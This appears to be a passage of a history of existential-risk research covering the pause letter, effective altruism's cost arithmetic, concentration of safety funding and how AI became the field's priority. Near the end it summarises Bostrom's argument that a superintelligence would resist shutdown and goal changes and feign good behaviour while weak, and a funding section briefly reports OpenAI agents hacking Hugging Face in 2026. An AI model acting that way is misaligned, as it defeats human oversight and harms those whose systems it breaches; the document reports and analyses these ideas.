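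The institute's annual report places the letter alongside stronger AI rules in the European Union, hearings in Congress and the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. The European rules are the best-documented case, but they owe little to the letter. In 2021 the institute had urged officials to cover general-purpose models such as GPT-3. The Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed to exclude these models, but the French presidency introduced requirements for their developers in May 2022, ten months before the pause letter. If the institute influenced this, it did so through briefings, testimony and policy papers. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then gave legislators a much more vivid reason to keep the requirements.

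The letter may have helped to put the Bletchley summit on the British government's agenda. The institute sent recommendations before the summit, and governments followed one of them by planning further summits roughly every six months. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter had requested. California's legislature had endorsed the Asilomar principles, but in 2024 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have placed safety duties on the largest AI developers. The institute had made that bill the main focus of its American work that year.

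The institute's influence is least evident at the laboratories. In 2015 it asked researchers to study safety and offered to pay them, and many did. In 2023 it asked competing companies to pause but could offer them nothing in return, not even an assurance that their rivals would stop. Laboratory leaders themselves called for a slowdown in 2026, but by then more than three years had passed and their systems were far more capable, which gave them reasons independent of the institute's request.

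## How effective altruism supplied the field with arguments and people

The Future of Life Institute could pay researchers to study existential risks, but they first had to want to make a career of it, and from about 2010 effective altruists did much to persuade them. The effective altruism movement began with a focus on global poverty, which still ranks beside AI among its supporters' priorities.

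### From malaria to human extinction

In 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. Peter Singer had convinced Ord that people have as strong a duty to help a stranger 10,000 miles away as someone drowning in front of them. Ord added that some health programmes in poor countries did far more good per dollar than others. As Sandberg summarises the finding, a donor who failed to compare them could easily lose 99% of the benefit.

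Ord's data led Benjamin Todd to found the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours with MacAskill in 2011. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the best treatments in the data were about 60 times as cost-effective as the median one. Errors had exaggerated the top result, but a large gap remained after correction. The founders reasoned that if the choice of treatment mattered that much, the choice of problem might matter even more. They looked next at factory-farmed animals and then at future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. They first came across the argument about future generations through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

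Nick Beckstead developed that argument at length in a 2013 philosophy thesis. Beckstead also discussed "broad" ways to improve the future, such as better schools and political systems. 80,000 Hours preferred work on particular risks, partly because so many people already work on education.

The movement leaned towards utilitarianism from the start. Its founders seriously considered the name "Effective Utilitarian Community", according to Beard and Torres.

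### The three-part test

Effective altruists compare problems by scale, solvability (also called tractability) and neglectedness. Open Philanthropy devised the test, and 80,000 Hours worked with FHI staff to make it more exact. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is the good that would come from solving the problem, solvability is the share of it that doubling the present effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how little effort it now gets. A forum post, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, writes these out as ratios:

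(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The middle terms cancel. Suppose solving a problem completely would save a million lives, so each 1% solved saves 10,000. Suppose also that doubling spending on it would solve 10% of the problem, or roughly 0.1% for each 1% of extra money. If the world spends $100 million on the problem, another $1 million is a 1% increase. That increase saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 1,000 lives, at $1,000 each. If the world already spent $10 billion, the same $1 million would save only ten lives.

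The test therefore favoured obscure dangers. Using figures from around 2017, 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* put yearly spending at more than $300 billion on climate change, $1 billion on preventing extreme pandemics and $10 million on AI safety research. The charity conceded that existential risks were harder to make progress on than global health, but thought their scale and neglect more than made up for this.

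A problem's score depends on how broadly it is defined. "Malaria" scores better than "global health" because it is one of the most promising parts of global health, so anyone who wants a good score can define a problem narrowly. Solvability is mostly a guess if nobody has solved a similar problem. As 80,000 Hours admits, neglect is a good sign only if other people have stayed away for bad reasons, and they may have stayed away because the problem is hopeless. Another forum post, *Against neglectedness*, argues that the charity gives neglect too much weight.

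### What it costs to save a life

Suppose that $1 billion lowers the chance of human extinction this century by 0.01 percentage points. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of lives saved is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

That is $1,250 per life. 80,000 Hours assumed the same ratio, $100 billion for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, and called its estimate an informed guess. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so the table shows what $1 billion would buy if it reduced the risk by less. The last column counts only future people, using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives still to come on Earth.

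| Reduction in risk from $1 billion | Present lives saved | Cost per present life | Cost per future life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 | 0.1 cents |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 | 1 cent |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 | 10 cents |

Estimates from different years put the cost of saving a child's life through the best malaria charities between $3,000 and $7,500. If only people alive today count, reducing extinction risk costs less per life saved than these charities in the top row of the table, but more in the other two rows. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Greg Lewis assumed that lowering the risk from 1% to 0.99% would take $1 billion every year for a century. That total of $100 billion is a hundred times the cost in the top row, and Lewis's average estimate was about $300,000 per life. 80,000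 Hours replied that the risk was several times higher than 1% and that the next $1 billion would achieve more than Lewis assumed.

Even $300,000 is cheap by government standards. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) points out that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Governments therefore have good reason to spend more on these risks, as Richard Posner had argued, whatever they think about future generations. It is much less clear that donors should fund work on these risks rather than on malaria.

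If the figures in the last column are right, counting future generations decides that choice. Even in the bottom row, the cost is ten cents per future life, so the donor hardly needs to know how effective the donation is.

### The dispute over the size of the future

MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defended this conclusion in "The Case for Strong Longtermism". They argued that in today's most important decisions, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. One of their examples was the search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s, which they estimated had saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each.

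David Thorstad, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepted their utilitarian assumptions for the sake of argument but disputed their arithmetic. To last a billion years, humanity must survive every century in that span. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) pointed out that even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so requires the risk to stay below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

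*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, uses a simple model that Ord had proposed. Let each century of human life have value *v*, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected value of surviving this century is then:

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries' worth of value, not millions. Now suppose that a project removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk but does nothing about later ones. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so it is worth:

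*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. People who think the risk is very high therefore can't argue that this makes reducing it more valuable, because a higher risk also shortens the future they hope to save.

Thorstad applied this reasoning to a well-known estimate for biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by a hundredth. On their most favourable model, each year of life saved would cost between 12.5 cents and $5. They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another million years and that the reduction would last throughout. Thorstad limited the effect to this century and set the total risk from all causes at 20% per century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, against about $100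 for good global health programmes. If the total risk is only 1% per century, though, biosecurity costs $50 or less per year of life, which is cheaper than those programmes.

The future may also contain far fewer people than the Earth could support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion in place of 10¹⁶, the top row of the table gives $333 per future life. But the population estimate assumes that birth rates stay low for centuries, and nobody has a good record of forecasting births that far ahead.

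Longtermists most often reply that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.001% in each later one, surviving this century is worth about 100,000 centuries. Removing a hundredth of this century's risk is then worth 200 centuries, compared with a hundredth of a century in the simple model. Supporters suggest that settlements on other planets or a well-designed superintelligence could lower the risk this far. Thorstad finds the evidence for this weak.

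Longtermists can also answer that they need not be confident of a safe future. Someone who gives it only a 1% chance should still value the project at about two centuries, 200 times the figure from the simple model. One commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad, complained that academic critics neglect this kind of uncertainty. The appeal to uncertainty is the strongest reply to Thorstad's figures, but it makes the project's value depend almost entirely on the probability of lasting safety, and there is little evidence for any particular number. If the probability is tiny, the argument has the same problem as Pascal's mugging, in which a very small chance of a huge payoff dominates the decision.

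In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extended the simple model to cover risks that change over time and precautions that last for different periods. This helps identify which assumptions matter most, but more modelling can't show whether the risk will fall. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (May 2025) was still asking the movement's forum whether it had a good answer.

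The claim that existential risk is astronomically more important than everything else drew many effective altruists away from work on poverty. Thorstad's objections weaken that claim, but they don't affect the estimates for people now alive.

### From argument to workforce

80,000 Hours takes its name from the number of hours in a typical career. It offers free individual advice, a job board, a podcast and long guides to problems it considers important. In its early years it was best known for promoting "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate more, but it later put much more emphasis on working on problems directly.

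The charity also applied its cost arithmetic to careers. It suggested that 10,000 talented people could reduce existential risks by something like 1%, each saving 1,000 present lives on average. These figures are consistent if the total risk is about 10% and these people remove a hundredth of it. With 10 billion people alive, that would save 10 million lives. As with the $1 billion estimate, nobody has tested whether 10,000 people could do this.

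The same reasoning made recruitment look like an excellent use of time. If someone spends a year talking to promising people and persuades one of them to join, two people will spend their careers on the problem instead of one. 80,000 Hours described this as an annual return of about 100%. Giving What We Can had already set up chapters around the world, and student groups at many universities ran weekly discussion courses that started with global health and moved on to existential risk.

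Some of the people who became interested in existential risk found places at Oxford. The Global Priorities Project, which the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, advised on policy for unprecedented technological risks. FHI's scholarships gave newcomers a way into research. Students and academics at Stanford and Cambridge later started existential-risk programmes with summer fellowships.

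Others joined the field through the internet. In November 2006 FHI helped start *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about rationality and the future, which gave rise to LessWrong. The Effective Altruism Forum later became the movement's main place to publish research, advertise jobs and discuss both. A student could read a calculation there, question its author and apply to work with them without going through a journal or a professor.

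Nobody knows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. Recruiting through one movement also had a drawback, because newcomers had often learned the same arguments from the same guides. Beard and Torres complain that effective altruists tend to repeat uncritically claims about the enormous expected value of reducing risk, though they acknowledge that the movement has discussed the stranger implications at length.

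### What supporters say they care about

The movement has surveyed its supporters since 2014. In 2015 they clearly ranked global poverty and health first. The 2019 survey, which drew about 2,500 responses, included a question about whether people had changed their main cause since joining. Rethink Priorities, a research group that analyses the surveys, found that 42% had. Of those, 57% had switched away from global poverty and 54% had switched to the long-term future or catastrophic risks, which is nearly a quarter of all respondents in each case.

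By 2022, when about 3,500 people took part, *EA Survey* respondents rated global poverty and AI risk highest, with biosecurity close behind (Jamie E and Moss, 2024). In the 2024 survey, about 1,850 people rated the causes. Around 70% called AI risk a top or near-top priority, and roughly the same share said this of global health and poverty. Asked to divide the movement's resources, they gave on average 37% to people alive now, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals.

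The most involved supporters give existential risk higher priority than others do. Highly engaged respondents gave 39% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 30% among the rest. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* calls engagement "by far the strongest predictor" of priorities. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who spend time on them, or that people who care most about poverty leave when they find others talking about AI. The 2019 answers show that many respondents changed their minds, but people who had left the movement were unlikely to answer.

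Support for AI work rose between 2022 and 2024 while agreement with longtermism fell very slightly. Some supporters may now think the danger to people alive today is enough to justify the work, without the argument about future generations. Still, people who accept longtermism rate AI risk higher than those who don't.

### The movement and the field in 2026

Effective altruism still supplies many of the field's researchers and much of its money, even after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, but the field and the movement are distinct. Most of the movement's supporters in the 2024 survey wanted the larger share of resources to go to people and animals alive now. Some of the field's institutions, such as the Global Challenges Foundation, owe little to the movement, and many third-wave researchers reject its ethics or its methods.

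Effective altruism's closest link to the field is now AI, which 80,000 Hours made its main focus in 2025. In its recent guide, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with about 20 in its earlier article on existential risks. By the movement's own test, this fiftyfold increase makes each additional worker much less valuable, unless the danger has grown or become easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI first because it now expects very powerful systems much sooner and thinks some of the risks they pose have only tens of people working on them.

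## Who pays for the research, and how concentrated the money is

A few people who made fortunes in technology pay for most existential-risk research. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who give mainly through Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Governments also pay for some work, though mostly on related subjects such as the reliability of AI systems.

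Ten years ago, AI safety research received far less money. In 2016 the largest group doing technical research on AI safety was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. It had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed about 200 times that budget to AI safety.

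### What the totals include

These are the foundation's own totals, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million in part of the year |

"AI safety" here covers technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people. The two columns together made up about 40% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare.

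The figures are commitments, so researchers will receive some of the money years later. In 2026 the foundation's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Outsiders' counts can differ widely from these. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* used the foundation's public grant database and counted $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of the $168 million. The post covered only research on risks from advanced AI, and its figures were last updated in January 2025, when the database was probably still missing some 2024 grants.

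Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants from Tallinn, but $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which he pays only if other donors also give. Most of the money was for AI. The recommendations also included $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and $30,000 for ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a disaster.

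Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise part of their earnings to charity, reports that donors contributed $10.8 million to its catastrophic-risk programme in 2025, including gifts to a separate fund that invests for the long term. This figure counts donations received rather than grants made. The programme specialises in private talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts, much as Pugwash did. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists an October 2026 grant of $80,000 to study how a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. Founders Pledge staff also advise rich donors who make grants directly, and these can be much larger, such as $2.5 million for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024.

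Government money is the hardest to count. America's National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, but a quarter of it came from Open Philanthropy. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce on large AI models. A year earlier, its main research funder had offered £117 million to train doctoral students in AI, in areas including farming, defence and trustworthy systems. Counting all of that as AI safety funding can make the field look several times richer than it is.

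Most totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated this spending at four companies by multiplying the number of staff by an average salary, then doubling the result to cover computers, offices and other expenses. It arrived at about $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). The companies have grown enormously since, so the figure is now certainly too low.

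### Choosing the grants

Coefficient Giving's staff find most projects through their own research rather than through applications. One staff member investigates a possible grant, and typically only one other person has to actively approve it. In 2026, 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation agreed to give him $10 million for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for a new research organisation called Resolution.

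The foundation streamlined its procedures because its leaders think very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. That is a good reason for speed, but the streamlined procedures leave fewer people to notice a mistake. The foundation has about 70 staff working on AI safety and a billion dollars to commit, which is about $14 million a year per employee.

Tallinn's fund uses software in its "S-Process", short for "simulation process". The process begins with evaluators called recommenders, of whom there were twelve in 2025. Each estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and how quickly that value falls as the organisation gets more money.

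Suppose a recommender gives 10 points to the first $100,000 for group A and 4 points to the next $100,000, and gives 7 and 6 points to the same portions for group B. With $300,000 to spend, the highest-scoring portions are A's first and both of B's, so A gets $100,000 and B gets $200,000. Tallinn scores the recommenders in a similar way, according to how much he values letting each one direct more of his money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their scores, the software simulates many ways of dividing the budget, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

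An organisation receives the sum of what different recommenders would give it, so it doesn't need majority support. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from three recommenders on a special "Freedom Track". The six recommenders on the main track accounted for the other $46,000. Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, which suggests that few people are available to judge this work.

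The method helps unusual projects that a committee might reject. It is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, because one recommender's mistake can fund a bad project. Tallinn can change the result, which is a partial safeguard. He had expected to spend $2 million to $4 million on the Freedom Track's recommendations and spent almost $14 million.

### The largest funder's share

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey of grant-makers, makes it possible to estimate roughly how concentrated the funding is. Many of its numbers are guesses from public information, and those for 2026 are forecasts. The $350 million figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year.

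| Funder of AI safety | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$554 million** | **$1,780 million** |

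Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and should supply about 56% in 2026. Using the foundation's own figure of $351 million instead of the $400 million lowers the 2025 share only slightly, to 70%.

If a funder with share *s* of the total halves its budget and the others keep theirs the same, the total falls by *s*/2. If the largest funder had done this in 2025, the field would have lost $200 million, or 36% of its funding. The other funders gave $154 million, so they would have had to increase their giving by 130% to make up the loss. On the 2026 forecast, the total would fall by 28%, and the others would need to increase their giving by 64%.

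The real damage would probably be greater, because some of the smaller funders distribute money they receive from the largest one. In 2022, for instance, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income came from Open Philanthropy.

These shares apply to AI safety alone. Adding Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants and the $1 billion a year that 80,000 Hours once estimated for preventing extreme pandemics lowers the foundation's 2025 share to about 30%. But much of that billion comes from governments, and researchers who want to study human extinction can't usually apply for it.

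### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have found a second donor on the scale of Moskovitz and Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund that February. Nick Beckstead led it and William MacAskill advised it. They planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in the first year.

The team wanted to learn how to spend that much quickly. They gave more than 100 people each a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. They also held an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and funded 69 of them.

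By June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million. About $34 million went to effective altruism itself, $30 million to biological risks and recovery from catastrophe, and $20 million to AI. The total had reached $160 million by September, according to Fortune (2022).

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had been using customers' deposits to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The Future Fund's team resigned as the exchange collapsed. In a letter that Fortune (2022) published, they told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

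Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each. Howcroft also describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just begun a doctorate at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left on 1 February.

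Grantees who had already been paid might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law can require recipients to return payments that a company made in the 90 days before it failed, so that all its creditors share the loss, and in some cases the estate can also recover earlier payments. Many grantees had already spent the money on salaries, and others did not want to keep the proceeds of a fraud in any case.

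Recipients settled on very different terms. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the charity, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, had repaid $26.8 million, everything it received from FTX in 2022. The charity also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations. The charity evaluator GiveWell returned $625,000 of the $1.5 million it had received through an intermediary. The Logic's *U of T prepares to return FTX research grant of nearly US$500K* reported that the University of Toronto chose to return its full grant of nearly $500,000.

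The FTX estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* notes that they collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, and decided the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing. The American deadline for new claims has since passed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, mentions a remaining risk for people with large grants in other countries, but describes it as mostly hypothetical.

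Open Philanthropy filled part of the gap. It had no money in FTX, but it suddenly faced many more funding requests while its own capital was shrinking, partly because Meta's shares had fallen. It paused most new longtermist grants until about the end of December, though it kept existing promises and handled urgent cases.

The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky used the pause to set a new standard. His staff ranked nearly all their grants from the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders, by asking which one they would make if they could make only one. He then compared the list with what the foundation could afford. If capital earns a yearly return *r* and has to last *n* years, the share of the original sum that it can spend each year is:

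*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

At a 5% return, this is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, estimated that only 55% of the foundation's recent grantmaking, by value, would have met the new standard. He emphasised that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and that the standard was higher because there was more competition for the money.

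Open Philanthropy also invited applications from grantees affected by FTX's collapse. It says it gave individuals $753,162 to help them change careers, and it supported some organisations separately. The collapse therefore left the field more dependent on its other large donor. Moskovitz later wrote that FTX had felt like the start of a wider group of donors, and that "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

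### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation gave its grantees far more warning. It had funded work on international security since 1984 and, by its own estimate, supplied around 45% of philanthropic funding for independent groups working on nuclear issues. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field. It made more than $30 million in closing grants (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*), and the last projects were due to end in 2024 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuclear Challenges*).

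The MacArthur Foundation had always meant its nuclear security programme to be temporary. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation decided to end it after a midpoint review. Outside evaluators had found no clear path from the foundation's strategy of reducing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium to the results it wanted. President Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement had made that strategy much harder. The evaluators did not judge the foundation's other nuclear grants, but those lost their funding too.

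Toma (2022) expected a gap in nuclear security funding of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new donors such as Longview. That is 0.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, but it mattered a great deal to a field with few other donors. MacArthur closed several large programmes within a few years, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*) that nuclear security had suffered most.

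MacArthur's departure matches the halving example more closely than FTX's collapse does, because it removed almost half the money from an established field. MacArthur gave three years' notice, so people had time to look for other work, but no comparable funder replaced it.

### Money from AI companies

By 2026 the prospect of a funding shortage had given way to the prospect of a large increase. Fortune reported in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, that the company's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. For every $10 billion the founders own, $8 billion would go to charity, more than four times the total forecast for AI safety in 2026. But the value of the pledge depends on the share price, and nobody knows how much will go to existential risk or when.

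The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large part of OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The $250 million in the table is an estimate of its spending on "AI resilience", which includes model safety, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Much of this falls outside existential-risk studies.

*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) puts the expected wave of giving at $40 billion. Coefficient Giving is spending faster partly to prepare for it, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. It has also been looking for other donors, who supplied more than $200 million of the money it directed in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz were approaching the rate of giving needed to spend down their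 fortune.

Having more funders should make the field less vulnerable to one person's change of mind, but it would offer less protection against a crash in AI shares, which could shrink several of these budgets at once. Even the older donors have ties to the industry. When Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, Tallinn led the investment, and former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Moskovitz and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures also invested.

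### Whether funders shape the conclusions

Critics fear that researchers with so few possible donors will avoid saying anything they guess those donors would dislike, even if the donors never ask them to. After Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the field's methods in 2021, they reported that senior scholars had privately warned them that people who criticised effective altruism's leading figures could lose their funding. Cremer and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

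Donors' influence on the choice of subjects is easier to show. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. One was "digital minds", the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Moskovitz explained in the comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures* that defending every unusual grant used up time and energy. He also worried that work on digital minds made concern about AI look like a fear of conscious machines, as in *The Terminator*.

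Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, answered that a movement trying to control artificial minds should ask whether those minds have moral value. He also said that the foundation's staff were reluctant to support unusual work more generally. Moskovitz accepted, based on this account, that his decisions had had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, along with more AI policy work from the political right.

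One couple's doubts therefore kept their money out of a subject for more than a year. There is much less evidence that donors have changed what researchers conclude. David Thorstad wrote some of his criticisms of longtermist calculations while working at the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. But published criticisms don't show how many others researchers dropped.

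The usual reply to concerns about concentrated funding is that nobody else would pay. One commenter on the 2024 announcement said that, as far as they could tell, everyone else on Earth gave less to their favourite causes than Moskovitz did. The Oxford institute's early years support this reply, since it had to study human enhancement and insurance to pay for its work on extinction.

The reply is less convincing if the largest donor also discourages others. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund his work on Tallinn's grant process and on Lightspeed Grants, a related scheme that he had hoped would attract new donors. He said its staff had also advised him against both. Another commenter thought it natural to leave the costs to Tallinn. Moskovitz apologised for any discouragement and agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder made it harder to find others.

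Wealth from AI companies creates a more direct conflict of interest. Redwood Research, which had Coefficient Giving as a major funder, helped to investigate after a group of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If Redwood had relied on the OpenAI Foundation instead, a damaging report could have lowered the value of the OpenAI shares that funded its salaries.

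## How artificial intelligence became the main priority

In 2002 Nick Bostrom thought that badly programmed superintelligence was less likely to cause human extinction than nanotechnology, nuclear war or the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. AI was one of several topics at the Future of Humanity Institute's 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, where the median participant in a poll gave superintelligence a 5% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, the same as weapons built with nanotechnology. By 2025 the field's largest funder was committing more than five times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity, and few people in the field still worked on nanotechnology.

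### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

One small group had worked on AI from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at the age of 20, with money from the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The "singularity" was the moment when machines more intelligent than people would change the world too quickly for anyone to predict. At first Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Within a few years he decided that this assumption was a serious mistake and somebody had to work out how to give such a machine safe goals before anyone built one.

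Few academics took the institute seriously, but it reached programmers and investors. Yudkowsky's blog posts attracted the first readers of LessWrong, and from 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. It sold the conference in 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers studied mathematical questions, such as how a machine could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. In 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that their main research programme had largely failed, and they later turned to persuading governments and the public that nobody should build superintelligence. MIRI has influenced the history of AI more through its readers, some of whom went on to run or fund AI companies, than through its theorems.

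### A chapter that became a book

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon grew too large, and Bostrom decided to write only about AI. He circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at the institute's first conference on AI. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, was one of the speakers. The institute then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. So AI had become the institute's priority well before the book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

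Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a machine roughly as capable as a human researcher could help to improve its own design, and might become far more capable than all of humanity within days or months. High intelligence would not make its goals humane, because a system can pursue almost any goal intelligently, including making as many paperclips as possible. Whatever its goal, the system would have reasons to avoid being switched off, to prevent people from changing its goals and to gather resources, since each would help it succeed. It might also behave well while it was weak and stop once nobody could correct it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. Bostrom concludes that people must work out how to control a superintelligence before they build the first one, because they might not get a second attempt.

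Critics doubted that one system could pull so far ahead of its rivals, or that it would pursue a single fixed goal so rigidly. But Ough reports that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised the book publicly, and that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Progress in AI also helped the book find readers. In 2012 a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Both results made superintelligence look much less like science fiction, though neither showed that it was near. AI researchers discussed the danger with Bostrom and Yudkowsky at the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

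### Ord's ranking of the dangers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the total at one in six, and AI accounted for more than half.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with people's | 1 in 10 | 100 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 33 times |
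| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 33 times |
| Other human-made dangers, such as lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 | 20 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | equal |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | equal |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | equal |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in a million | a thousandth |

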